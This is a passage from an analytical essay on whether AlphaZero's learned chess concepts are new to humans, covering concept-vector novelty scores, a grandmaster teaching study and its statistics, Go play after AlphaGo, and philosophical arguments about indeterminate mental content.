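Representing AlphaZero's games at layer 19 takes 412 more directions than representing human games, or about 5% more. The researchers therefore concentrated their search on layers 19 and 23, where the difference was largest. In the raw input, human games take slightly more directions, so the researchers infer that the difference does not come from a greater variety of positions in AlphaZero's games.

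That inference is not secure. The rank of the input depends on how many independent patterns of single entries occur, such as a rook on a1 or a king on g1, so it doesn't have to rise when familiar pieces on familiar squares occur in new combinations. The network's layers do respond to combinations, so AlphaZero's games could have a higher rank at layer 19 just because they contain more unusual arrangements of pieces. A grandmaster might understand those arrangements without often reaching them.

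To score an individual concept vector, the researchers find the main directions in the activations from human games, h₁, h₂ and so on, and those from AlphaZero's games, a₁, a₂ and so on. They then compare how well the first k directions of each kind can rebuild v:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

The sums run from 1 to k, and the coefficients βᵢ and γᵢ take whatever values give the smallest error. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games rebuild the vector better. Schut and colleagues accept a vector only if the score is positive for every k they try, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Taken together, the filters leave

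0.024 × 0.729 ≈ 0.017

or about 1.7% of the original candidates.

A vector can pass even when human games account for nearly all of it. For example, the score is positive if human directions leave an error of 0.05 and AlphaZero's leave 0.04. The method also favours a positive score because every candidate comes from lines that AlphaZero considered in its own games. It is therefore perhaps more surprising that over a quarter of the vectors failed than that the rest passed.

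The larger difficulty is that both sets of activations come from AlphaZero. The "human" set records how AlphaZero's network responds to positions from grandmaster games, and the players may have thought about those positions differently. If the network represents an attacking idea that neither player noticed, that idea is still included in the human set. A concept can also look new because human games rarely reach the positions where it applies. Grandmasters know many endings that they seldom play out, because one side resigns or the players agree to a draw.

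The novelty score therefore measures whether a vector is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, as AlphaZero's network represents both. This is a reasonable way to choose teaching material, since a grandmaster is more likely to learn something from unusual play, but it does not establish that a concept lies in M − H. The student's success on unseen prototypes does not establish this either, because a familiar idea would carry over to new positions just as well.

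### Whether the vectors are AlphaZero's own vocabulary

The method avoids one clear source of human bias, because nobody specifies which concepts to look for. It still depends on assumptions researchers made beforehand about the form a concept takes inside the network.

The method assumes that concepts are linear. Applied to Othello-GPT, it could have found directions for "mine" and "yours" but not for "black" and "white", which that network encodes only as a product of two quantities. Schut and colleagues accept that they may miss nonlinear concepts, and argue that linear ones have proved useful enough to study. The vectors they found may therefore be an unrepresentative sample of how AlphaZero divides up positions, though this does not cast doubt on the concepts they did find.

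The preference for sparse vectors could be a more serious problem, because it can distort a concept as well as miss it. As with McGrath and colleagues' sparse probes, the penalty discourages a vector from covering many squares. A concept that can apply anywhere on the board, such as a badly placed knight, may therefore be tied to the squares that mattered in the original position. Its prototypes may then have their pieces on similar squares, and a student could learn from them without acquiring the general idea.

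The method also looks for a single concept behind each plan, although Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a plan can involve several. Suppose AlphaZero prefers a line because it gains space and also protects the king. The solution might track either advantage or a mixture of the two, depending on which satisfies the constraints most easily. Adding lines that branch off later helps separate the advantages only if some of those lines have one without the other. A mixture could still pass the teaching test. If the two advantages often occur together in AlphaZero's games, lessons on one set of positions will carry over to the next, though the network may represent the advantages separately. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) also contrasts better and worse lines but learns a set of features, some for what the lines share and others for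 how they differ.

A further requirement is that AlphaZero actually uses the concept. Schut and colleagues tested this for the human themes in the Strategic Test Suite, with 100 puzzles for each theme. They pushed the activations z towards a theme's vector by replacing them with

z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v

where α and β control the size of the change and ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. They then checked how often the policy's favourite move was one of the puzzle's solutions. Amplifying the vectors could make AlphaZero better at the matching puzzles, and the vectors that had done best on held-out examples helped most.

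The change is odd because it also shrinks the original activations. With α at one half and β at 0.01, the value that worked best, it halves them and adds a vector only a hundredth as long as what remains. Shrinking alone would not explain why better vectors helped more, so the vectors probably do make a difference. But this evidence concerns themes that people had named and illustrated with puzzles. It supports the method in general and gives some reason to expect that the unlabelled vectors also affect play, though it does not show this for any of them. Each unlabelled vector came from a single position, where many other vectors would have satisfied the constraints.

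The researchers linked the unlabelled vectors to human concepts to get some idea of what the vectors mean. Schut compares this to explaining the Dutch word "gezellig", which has no English equivalent, through related words such as "fun" and "warmth". They used regression to find which human concepts help to predict each vector's score across positions, and which vectors help to predict each human concept's score. They drew a link wherever the relationship was statistically significant. This produced 180,609 of 625,681 possible links, or 29%, which was too many to print. One of AlphaZero's vectors is linked to space and to recapturing pieces, but links like these show only that the concepts tend to occur together.

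Schut recommends checking whether a model uses a concept, but adds that this is not always necessary when the aim is to find insights for people, because an insight's usefulness can matter more than strict faithfulness to the model. By that standard, a vector that mixes two of AlphaZero's concepts or captures only part of one could still succeed if chess players learn something from its prototypes.

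## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

After filtering their concept vectors, Schut and colleagues tried to teach some of the remaining concepts to four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each has won a world title, in classical chess, blitz or women's chess. Players this strong already know nearly everything in the chess literature, so anything they learned from AlphaZero would plausibly be new.

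### How the study worked

Each grandmaster received puzzles for three or four of the 13 concepts. Each puzzle was a prototype of one concept, and the correct answer was the move AlphaZero chose. In Phase 1, the players had two hours to solve four puzzles per concept. In Phase 2, they spent an hour going over the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred line and a few alternatives. In Phase 3, they had two hours to solve new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to Phase 1 or Phase 3. They didn't label the concepts, so the players had to work out for themselves what the puzzles had in common.

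Showing the grandmasters whole lines and not just single moves was probably a good choice. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), a study of Go players, suggests that people gain little from seeing only a program's moves, and more from seeing the reasoning behind them.

All four players did better in Phase 3. The published table does not say which player is which.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
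|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/12 | 5/12 |
| 2 | 4/12 | 7/12 |
| 3 | 3/12 | 5/12 |
| 4 | 6/16 | 7/15 |
| Total | 13/52 (25%) | 24/51 (47%) |

Results improved for eight of the concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

According to the 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues counted a correct move as wrong if the player's notes gave the wrong reason for it. They also gave no credit when a player mentioned AlphaZero's move in the notes but chose another, which happened often in Phase 3.

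An answer counts as "correct" if it agrees with AlphaZero's, which is not always the same as good chess. In one drawn position, AlphaZero pushed a pawn that immediately forced the draw. The grandmaster objected that this was the worst of the drawing moves in practice, because the others would have given a human opponent chances to go wrong. A player who learned to answer such puzzles as AlphaZero does would score higher in Phase 3 without becoming harder to beat.

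### Checking the statistics

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. The average is easy to confirm from the table:

(5 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 13 = 11/13 ≈ 0.85

The standard error is harder to reproduce. It estimates how far the average might be off by chance, and the usual formula is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the gains and n is the number of concepts. The table does not give the gain for each concept, but it limits how similar the gains can be. Two concepts got worse, so they lost at least two puzzles between them. The eight that improved must then have gained at least 13, to leave a net gain of 11. The gains are most alike if five concepts gained two puzzles, three gained one, three gained none and two lost one. In that case the squares of the gains add up to

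5 × 2² + 3 × 1² + 3 × 0² + 2 × (−1)² = 25

and

s = √((25 − 13 × (11/13)²) / 12) ≈ 1.14

standard error = 1.14 / √13 ≈ 0.32

The usual formula therefore gives a standard error of at least 0.32, more than two and a half times the published figure. Schut and colleagues may have calculated theirs differently.

With a standard error of 0.12, the average gain is seven standard errors above zero, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. With 0.32, it is only about 2.7 standard errors above zero, and a t-test gives a probability of about 2% for a result at least this far from zero if teaching had no effect. That passes the usual 5% threshold, but the 0.32 figure assumes the most favourable case. If the two concepts that got worse had lost two puzzles each, the standard error would be at least 0.42 and the result would no longer pass.

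A cruder test uses only the direction of change. Excluding the three ties, eight concepts went up and two went down. Ten flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 11% of the time.

Both tests also treat the 13 concepts as independent, but they are not, because each player contributed three or four. One player accounts for five of the eleven extra puzzles, and that player had solved none in Phase 1, so could not do worse. The counts are what one would expect if the grandmasters learned something, but they are weak evidence for it. Schut and colleagues say that the study is only a proof of concept and that statistical conclusions would require a larger one. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, a later paper, cites the study without this caution, as a case in which grandmasters applied an AI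 system's concepts after seeing a few examples.

### The missing comparison

Even a solid improvement would not show that the players had learned these particular concepts, because the study had no comparison group that trained on random positions. A grandmaster might also have improved after spending an hour on a dozen random AlphaZero positions. The tests on earlier versions of AlphaZero did include copies trained on random positions.

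Schut and colleagues raise a version of this worry, that Phase 2 may have primed the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves, whatever the concept. They think top players are less susceptible to this than others because they are always looking for unobvious ideas. That is reasonable, but before Phase 2 the players knew only that the positions could be of any kind. By the end of it they had seen 12 or 16 answers, many of them quiet moves that few people would consider. Knowing that the answer is likely to be such a move makes a puzzle easier to solve.

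Without recruiting anyone else, the study could have tested whether the improvement depended on the particular concepts each player studied. Since the players mostly studied different concepts, each could also have solved Phase 3 puzzles from concepts that only the others had studied. If they improved as much on those puzzles, the improvement would have little to do with which concepts they had studied.

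### A concept that a grandmaster seems to have learned

For one concept, a grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles in Phase 1 and two of the four in Phase 3. The published examples give some idea of what the player may have learned.

For White's ninth move in the first puzzle, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3, which puts the bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero chose 9.Bg5, which encourages Black to drive the bishop away by moving a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then goes back to e3. White has used an extra move to get Black's pawn to h6, where it weakens the king's shelter.

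One line shows how much the position of Black's h-pawn can matter. After some exchanges White's queen is on d4, and a black knight moves to g4, uncovering a bishop's attack on the queen. White ignores the attack and takes the knight, Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the usual piece values, White has given up nine points for six. White still stands better if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is exposed, but is lost if the pawn is on h7. The queen sacrifice is part of the case for 9.Bg5, but White can't count on getting to play it, because in AlphaZero's main line Black avoids it by exchanging a pair of knights first.

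In the second puzzle, White's king is on b1, and the grandmaster wanted to advance on the other side of the board with 21.g5. AlphaZero played 21.Qd2, a quiet move that stops a black knight from coming to e4 and prepares to push the b-pawn to b4. The push opens lines at a bad time for Black, though players are usually advised not to advance the pawns in front of their own king. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the queen move useful and the pawn push "not natural".

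In Phase 3 the same player found 24.Bb3, which forces a black rook into passive defence before White starts play on the other side of the board. The player also found 22...Bc6, a move for Black that discourages White from advancing a pawn and makes Black's pieces more active.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind these four moves as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. That description would fit a large share of the good moves in any grandmaster game, and they concede that it is "perhaps not immediately clear what the exact commonality between these examples is". The puzzles are grouped together because AlphaZero's activations for them satisfy the same inequalities. Two correct answers out of four give little evidence about whether the puzzles also share a chess idea.

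*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, doubts that the players lacked a concept. It argues that chess players often see a familiar idea on the board but reject it because they miss a critical move later in the line. 9.Bg5 is a good example, since the case for it depends on seeing that a queen sacrifice works with the pawn on h6 but fails with it on h7. Every grandmaster knows about provoking a pawn weakness, so the player in Phase 1 may instead have lacked AlphaZero's ability to calculate. An hour of study would hardly improve that ability, but it might teach a player which moves are worth calculating.

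### A concept that a grandmaster did not learn

Schut and colleagues also describe a case where the teaching failed. The concept was playing for space and active pieces with less material than the opponent. In Phase 1 the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, 33.g4, and understood the general plan, though not all the details. In Phase 3 AlphaZero's answer was 18.a4, which starts a pawn advance to break up Black's pawns instead of trying to regain White's lost material. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could move a rook to c5 and try to keep the extra material. In AlphaZero's analysis, White continues the advance and the rook on c5 is misplaced.

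The player therefore saw the right move and the main reply. The disagreement was about how good the resulting position was, particularly how much the material was worth compared with the space. Schut and colleagues think the concept may be inherently difficult or may need more examples.

### A new concept, a new combination or a new ranking

The grandmasters who improved may have acquired a new concept. They may instead have learned to combine familiar ideas in a new way, such as provoking a pawn move to make a queen sacrifice possible four moves later. Or they may have changed how they weigh familiar ideas, for example by valuing space more and material less.

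Schut and colleagues count all of these as knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack, but in their comments they mostly favour combinations and rankings. They write that the elements of the first concept are known from other contexts and only their joint use was surprising. They also think AlphaZero differs from people in which ideas it treats as relevant. Human players learn early to control the centre, develop their pieces and bring the king to safety, and these rules influence which moves they consider. AlphaZero never learned them as rules, and it readily switches from one side of the board to the other and puts less value on material. The failure with 18.a4 fits this account well, as do the notes in which players mentioned AlphaZero's move and then decided against it.

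An experiment could separate the three possibilities by teaching groups of strong players in different ways. One group would study a concept's prototypes, as in the original study. A second would read a description of the plan in ordinary chess language, and a third would get only advice on priorities, such as valuing space above a pawn. All three groups would then solve the same new puzzles. If the advice worked as well as the prototypes, a change in priorities would be enough to explain the improvement. If the description worked as well but the advice did not, the players had probably been missing a combination. The results would support a new concept only if the prototypes taught something that neither the description nor the advice did.

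Even then, the description might have been poor. Researchers could check with pairs of positions that match on every human concept they can measure but differ in their score on AlphaZero's vector. A player who had learned a new concept should be able to tell which position is the example of it, while one who had only rearranged old ideas would have to guess. The test should supply the relevant lines of play, so that differences in how well players calculate do not affect the result.

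The original study also asked the players for their chosen move or a ranked list of candidates. If AlphaZero's move was often on the Phase 1 lists and merely ranked higher in Phase 3, that would suggest the players had changed how they ranked moves they were already considering.

Schut and colleagues also interpret the concepts using a graph of links between AlphaZero's vectors and human concepts. The concept behind 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 has some of its strongest links with "space" and "recapture". A high score for the concept goes with a high score for White's space, which they explain by saying that the plan is to gain space. In the other direction the link is negative, so more space goes with a lower score for the concept, which they explain by saying that space is easier to gain when one has little of it. Both explanations are sensible, but one could find a similar explanation for almost any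 pattern of links.

The graph as a whole has better support. Networks trained on one concept's prototypes improved more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones, so the links seem to reflect something that carries over in learning. But the links cannot show whether a concept is new. Testing that would require measuring how much of the vector's score all the human concepts together fail to predict. If "space", "recapture" and the other human concepts predicted the score almost perfectly, the vector would be a combination of old ideas, whereas if they left much of it unpredicted, the vector could include a new one.

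### Whether machine concepts need new words

Schut and colleagues suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term. Their grandmaster study avoided having to name the concepts by teaching with examples. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, who was also one of the grandmaster study's researchers, directly address the need for new terms in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025).

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and conclude that understanding a machine is partly a problem of communication. People who need to discuss a new idea repeatedly tend to coin a word for it, as chess players did with "fork" and "pin". A good word leaves out enough detail to apply to many cases, keeps enough to be informative, and combines with other words. A new word also guards against assuming that a machine's concept matches a human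 one. When researchers found a neuron in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a label such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that the model's distinction probably differs from ours. A chess probe that succeeds for king safety could likewise be said to have found king safety-M, since we don't yet know how close the program's concept is to the human one.

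Hewitt and colleagues respond to several rival views. To those who expect larger models to come to share our concepts anyway, they reply that superhuman machines are likely to widen the gap again, though it may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people. Others think a complete map of a network's parts would make new words unnecessary. Hewitt and colleagues answer that such maps do not scale well to large models, and that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without coming to understand the worm. To those who want an exact account with no abstraction, they reply that some abstraction is unavoidable, since nobody thinks individual atoms are the right level of detail.

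Hewitt and colleagues accept that it may be possible to describe any concept in ordinary language, given enough words, but they argue that such long descriptions would be too clumsy to use. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we could not form words like "houseboat".

That is a good argument for coining words, but it does not show that the concepts are new. "Fork" is a useful word, and anyone who knows how the pieces move can learn it from a one-sentence definition. Names for AlphaZero's plans might also be useful, even if the plans consist entirely of old ideas. Some concepts may be impossible to define in human terms, as some philosophers have said of animals' thoughts, but the usefulness of a new word would not show which ones. Hewitt and colleagues also say that the grandmaster study showed AlphaZero's concepts to be "alien, but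 learnable", but the study's evidence is too weak to establish either claim.

Later experiments tested the proposal on language models. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) added invented words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small model from Google. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the researchers adjusted only the numbers for the new word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They trained one word on requests for "a ___ answer" paired with one-sentence answers. On average across seven such words, using the new word moved the model's answers 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples.

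The researchers then asked Gemma what the words meant, and checked each explanation by putting it into the request in place of the invented word. Detailed descriptions, which a larger model compiled from Gemma's answers, worked nearly as well as the words themselves, at 83% on average. Single-word synonyms did much worse, but some had surprising effects. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never been trained on the invented word. Its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms, because they have the same effect on the model as the invented word but seem unrelated to it to a human reader.

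These results concern language models, and little of the method would carry over to AlphaZero, which has no vocabulary to extend and cannot answer questions about what a word means. The seven words also stood for behaviours that people had chosen, such as brevity and flattery, so the results mostly show that people can give a model a new word for a human concept. With AlphaZero the problem is the opposite, because people are trying to learn the machine's concepts. Still, the word "lack" affected the model in a way that no English speaker would have predicted from its meaning, and a human label for one of AlphaZero's vectors could mislead people in the same way.

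### Human play in Go after AlphaGo

Four grandmasters make a very small sample, but Go offers a much larger one. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move with KataGo, a superhuman Go program:

quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

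A player's move scores 97% if it would win 52% of the time and KataGo's choice would win 55%. The quality of professional play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017.

Players also became more inventive. In each game, the researchers found the first move that made the sequence different from every earlier game in their collection. After 2016, this novel move tended to come earlier. Before then, novel moves had scored 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by

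0.60 + 0.52 ≈ 1.11

points, using unrounded figures. So departing from known play used to be costly, and the cost almost vanished. Novel moves were still about 0.09 points worse than the rest, so novelty did not become an advantage in itself.

Shin and colleagues considered whether the players had just memorised the programs' moves. About 40% of all human moves matched KataGo's choice, but quality also rose among the other 60%. It also rose after move 20, by which point 99% of games no longer match any earlier game, and in replies to moves that KataGo had not recommended. Memory of exact sequences cannot explain all of this, so the players must have learned something that carries over to new positions. Phase 3 of the grandmaster study was meant to detect this kind of learning too.

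The timing alone does not prove that the programs caused the improvement, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty led to better play. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that strengthens the case for a causal link. Korean players doing army service, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

It is less clear what the professionals learned. Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024 in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, and found that the programs had only a modest and short-lived effect on how games begin. The mix of first and second moves changed abruptly around 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its earlier level. On a map of the first 50 moves, existing groups of openings expanded somewhat, but no new groups appeared.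 Openings had changed far more in the early 1930s, when young professionals in Japan abandoned centuries-old patterns.

The two studies are compatible because a game can begin in a familiar way and still reach a new position by move ten. Together they suggest that professionals found better moves in types of opening they already knew. That looks more like recombining and reranking old ideas than acquiring new ones, though move records alone cannot rule out that some players now think about the same openings using new concepts.

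## The case that the agent's concepts are indeterminate

Suppose a pattern in a network's activations is strong in most positions with an exposed king and also in most positions with enemy pieces near the king. A researcher who can't decide what the pattern stands for might be in any of three situations.

According to the ignorance claim, the pattern stands for one definite thing, but researchers cannot tell which. According to the vocabulary claim, it stands for something definite that no human phrase matches, so "exposed king" is at best an approximation. According to the no-fact claim, nothing settles whether it stands for an exposed king, nearby enemy pieces or something else. Only the no-fact claim is a claim of content indeterminacy. Better experiments could show researchers what the pattern stands for, and new words could describe it, but neither would help if there were no fact to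 discover or name.

People who doubt that AlphaZero has human concepts sometimes switch between the vocabulary claim and the no-fact claim, although the two conflict. The vocabulary claim implies that the program's concepts are definite, and anyone who looks for "alien" concepts in a chess program relies on it. If the no-fact claim held for all of the program's concepts, there would be no definite alien concept to find.

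### Translating an unknown language

The best-known argument for a no-fact claim is about words. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unfamiliar language without a dictionary or an interpreter. The speakers assent to "gavagai" whenever a rabbit is in view, so the linguist writes down "rabbit". But in a passage that *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge* reproduces, Quine points out that the word might apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to undetached rabbit parts. Nobody sees a rabbit without seeing a stage of one and some of its parts, so the speakers would assent in the same situations whichever of these the word meant.

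The linguist cannot settle the translation by asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, because the question contains a foreign expression for "same". A translator who prefers "rabbit stage" can take that expression to mean "belongs to the same rabbit as". Quine concluded that several complete translations would fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them right. He thought behaviour could settle how to translate the words for "not" and "and", so he did not consider all translations equally good.

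The structure of a language also narrows the choice. *Can we really know what animals are thinking?* (Beck, 2019) illustrates this with German. If German speakers accept "Schnee ist weiss", a foreigner learns very little, because the sentence could express many truths. If they also accept "Schnee ist kalt" and reject "Schnee ist rot", the foreigner can start to guess what "Schnee" means, because the same word recurs. A game agent has no sentences, so the nearest thing it has to a recurring word is a direction in its activations that contributes to many different computations.

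### What a dog believes

Animals are closer to game agents because they have no words to translate. In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, Stich (1979) considers a dog, Fido, who watches his master bury a meaty bone and then digs at the spot. It seems natural to say that Fido believes there is a bone in the yard, but he knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would ignore the tiny bones of the middle ear, and a plastic bone covered in flavoured soy protein might well fool him. The way he sorts objects only partly matches our concept of a bone.

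The philosopher David Armstrong had argued that such a belief has an exact content that nobody knows yet. On his view, the dog has a canine concept that applies to much the same things as our word "bone", and animal psychologists may need generations of work to state it exactly. Stich supposes that they have finished this work and found that Fido responds to an object exactly when it has properties P₁, P₂ and so on up to Pₙ, which specify shapes, textures and organic molecules. We still could not state Fido's belief. He doesn't believe that there is a bone in front of him, for the reasons already given, and a belief about P₁ to Pₙ would require a knowledge of geometry and chemistry. Stich concludes that we can comfortably assign a content to someone's belief only if we share a large network of related beliefs with them, so learning more about dogs would not remove the difficulty.

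Armstrong also needed a way of ascribing beliefs that lets us swap one predicate for another with the same extension. Stich shows how strange this would be in ordinary English. Suppose Jones believes that the department chairman is going to audit his class, and the people who are going to audit it happen to be exactly those who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. It does not follow that Jones believes the chairman has seen a giant panda born in captivity.

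Stich grants that Armstrong could introduce a new verb, "believes*", for which the inference holds. McGrath and colleagues have in effect done this with "represents", since coextensive concepts are identical under their definition of a concept. In that technical sense, we could learn everything about Fido's concept from the psychologists' list. On the thin reading of concepts, an agent only has to sort cases and act on the sorting. Stich's argument is therefore much weaker against that reading than against a claim that AlphaZero thinks what a grandmaster thinks.

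Stich (1983), in *A Content Theory of Belief*, describes Fido, a dog who has chased a squirrel and is now barking at the foot of an oak. Most people would say that he believes the squirrel is up the tree. But Fido would react the same way to some other animals, and even to a machine with the right shape and smell. Stich coins the word "furrel" for everything Fido treats like a squirrel. When Fido chases a furrel that is not a squirrel, he may wrongly believe that it is a squirrel, or rightly believe that it is a furrel. Stich thinks common sense has no comfortable answer as to which of these Fido believes.

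In 1979 he called the question of whether animals have beliefs moot. By 1983 he thought that to ascribe a belief is to claim that it resembles one of our own, and that the context determines how close the resemblance must be. "Fido believes that the squirrel is up the tree" can be true when a neighbour asks why Fido is barking, and false when a psychologist asks what Fido can tell apart. Similarly, "AlphaZero thinks Black's king is unsafe" might be true in a commentary on a game and false in a study of AlphaZero's activations.

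Donald Davidson's "Rational Animals" (1982) goes further and denies that dogs have beliefs at all. It begins with Norman Malcolm's story of a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't notice and paws at the oak. Malcolm told the story to show that dogs think, but Davidson denied that it did. According to *Donald Davidson*, a lecturer's summary of the essay, he argued that a creature has beliefs only if it can recognise that a belief might be mistaken, and that it can learn this only by communicating with others. A lone monkey that ignores a lion may suffer for it, but it could not think that it had made a mistake. On this view the dog has no beliefs whose contents could be indeterminate. AlphaZero would also fail Davidson's test, so the question of which concept it has would not arise.

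In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Newen and Starzak (2022) call Davidson's argument ontological and Stich's epistemological, and reject both. They object that the strongest version of the argument makes even human belief too intellectual. "Epistemological" does not fit Stich's argument very well, since he thought that knowing more about dogs would not help us say what they believe.

### Definite thoughts that words do not fit

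Jacob Beck defends something close to the vocabulary claim in "Why We Can't Say What Animals Think" (2013), although he calls it the indeterminacy thesis. As Danón quotes it in *El pensamiento animal y su expresión lingüística* (2016), the thesis is that we cannot currently characterise the contents of animals' minds precisely in language. This is a limit on what people can put into words, and the contents themselves could still be perfectly definite.

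Beck considers four explanations for why we lack precise translations of animal thoughts: that researchers have not had enough time, that animals cannot tell us what they think, that the contents of their thoughts are alien to us, and that their thoughts have a different format from sentences. He accepts only the last. Forty years of research have taught us a great deal about animal minds without producing precise translations, so lack of time alone doesn't seem to be the problem. Experiments can often replace conversation, since we can find out whether someone prefers pears to apples by offering both. Scholars also learn to understand alien ideas, such as Aristotle's notion of *psyche*.

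Beck explains the difference in format with the *Mona Lisa*. "A woman smirking slyly" is true of the painting, but it also fits countless other sly smirks. A list of the colour at every point would be exact, but it would be a set of instructions for reproducing the painting, not a translation of it. A printout of a layer's 16,384 activations would be like the list of colours. Another program could reconstruct the layer's state from it, but nobody would learn from it what the state stands for.

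Danón agrees that format causes some of the trouble but thinks that differences in content do too. She borrows Dennett's distinction between expressing a content and describing it. English may have no phrase that expresses Aristotle's concept of *psyche*, but a historian can still describe in English how that concept differs from modern ones. The scholar in Beck's example may have learned only to describe the concept, so the example shows less than Beck needs.

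The evidence from chess supports Danón. The sparse features that Lin and colleagues extracted from Leela Chess Zero all have the same format, because each is a direction in the activations. But the phrase "an enemy knight stands on it" matches one feature perfectly in their sample, while the nearest phrase for another misses most of the squares it should cover. If format were the only obstacle to translation, both features should be hard to put into words. Beck could reply that a phrase can pick out the right squares without having the same content as the feature, but then even a perfect match would not count as a translation.

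*Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001), a dissertation from the University of Toronto, looks for theories of content that do not depend on sentences. One candidate is Robert Stalnaker's theory, in which the content of a belief is the set of possible situations where it is true. For a chess agent, the content of a concept would be the set of positions it is true of. We would then not need to find the right phrase for the concept, but we could not distinguish two concepts that are true of the same positions.

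### The frog and the fly

Many philosophers hope to find natural facts that make contents definite even without language. A simple proposal is that an internal state stands for whatever causes it, so a state caused by dogs means "dog". But other things may cause the same state, such as a blow to the head, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. On this proposal, the state then seems to mean "dog or blow to the head", which would make it correct even when the blow causes it. Fodor's "Semantics, Wisconsin Style" (1984) made this famous as the disjunction problem. He thought a theory of content had to solve it, and did not conclude that contents are indeterminate.

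Some theories hold that a state stands for whatever natural selection gave it the function of detecting. The standard test case is a frog that snaps at small dark moving things, most of which are flies. Selection may have favoured the frog's visual system because it detects flies or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out, because it detects black dots, which led the frog to flies because flies look like black dots. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, reports that defenders of this approach have at various times chosen "fly", "frog food" and "small dark moving thing" as the content of the frog's state. Even if they settled on "fly", Quine's problem would return, because a detector of fly stages would feed the frog just as well.

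Frances Egan thinks that no natural relation determines a single content. A scientific theory of frog vision describes the frog's internal states, the computations that connect them and what the states correlate with in the frog's normal surroundings. She thinks this is enough to explain how the frog succeeds. Describing a state as representing something adds a gloss, an informal characterisation that serves the theorist's purposes. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, which discusses her 2025 book, Egan matches each label to a purpose. "Fly" suits an account of the frog's place in its environment, "food" an account of how the process helps it survive, and "small dark moving thing" an account of its prey-catching mechanism. English has an ordinary word for flies but none for fly stages, which is reason enough to choose "fly" over "fly stage".

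Egan therefore accepts that no fact about the frog by itself settles which label is correct, but holds that a theorist's purpose can still single one out. A reader of the precis objected that theorists cannot decide which correlations matter unless they already see the frog as catching prey, so interpretation enters from the start. Egan replied that theorists may describe what they are explaining in such terms without the explanation depending on them. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* argues against her that content does have a role in explanation. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, find it awkward that she treats the internal states as real but their contents as a matter of usefulness.

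### The argument applied to game agents

The considerations about rabbits, dogs and frogs suggest the following argument:

1. An ascription of a concept is uniquely correct only if something about the agent favours it over its rivals.
2. Some rival ascriptions agree on every position the agent meets.
3. The agent's training, behaviour and activations favour none of these rivals over the others.
4. So none of these ascriptions is uniquely correct.

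A common chess endgame shows what such rivals might look like. White has a passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop, and wants to promote it to a queen. Only Black's king can catch it, and White's king is too far away to help. If it is White's turn, the king catches the pawn exactly when

d ≤ n, where d = max(|f|, |r|)

Here n is the number of moves the pawn needs to promote, and f and r are the numbers of files and ranks between the king and the promotion square. Only the larger of f and r matters, because a king that moves diagonally crosses a file and a rank at once. The pawn promotes on White's nth move, when the king has made n − 1 moves. The king can then capture the new queen on Black's nth move if it started no more than n moves away.

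To judge whether the defending king can catch a passed pawn, chess players picture a square with one side running from the pawn to the last rank, and check whether the king is inside it. For a white pawn on a5, the corners are a5, a8, d8 and d5. "The king is inside the pawn's square" describes where the king stands now, while "the king wins the race" describes what will happen if both sides play well. On an open board, they are true of exactly the same positions. So is "the game is drawn" when only the kings and the pawn are left, because White wins if the pawn gets through and cannot win otherwise.

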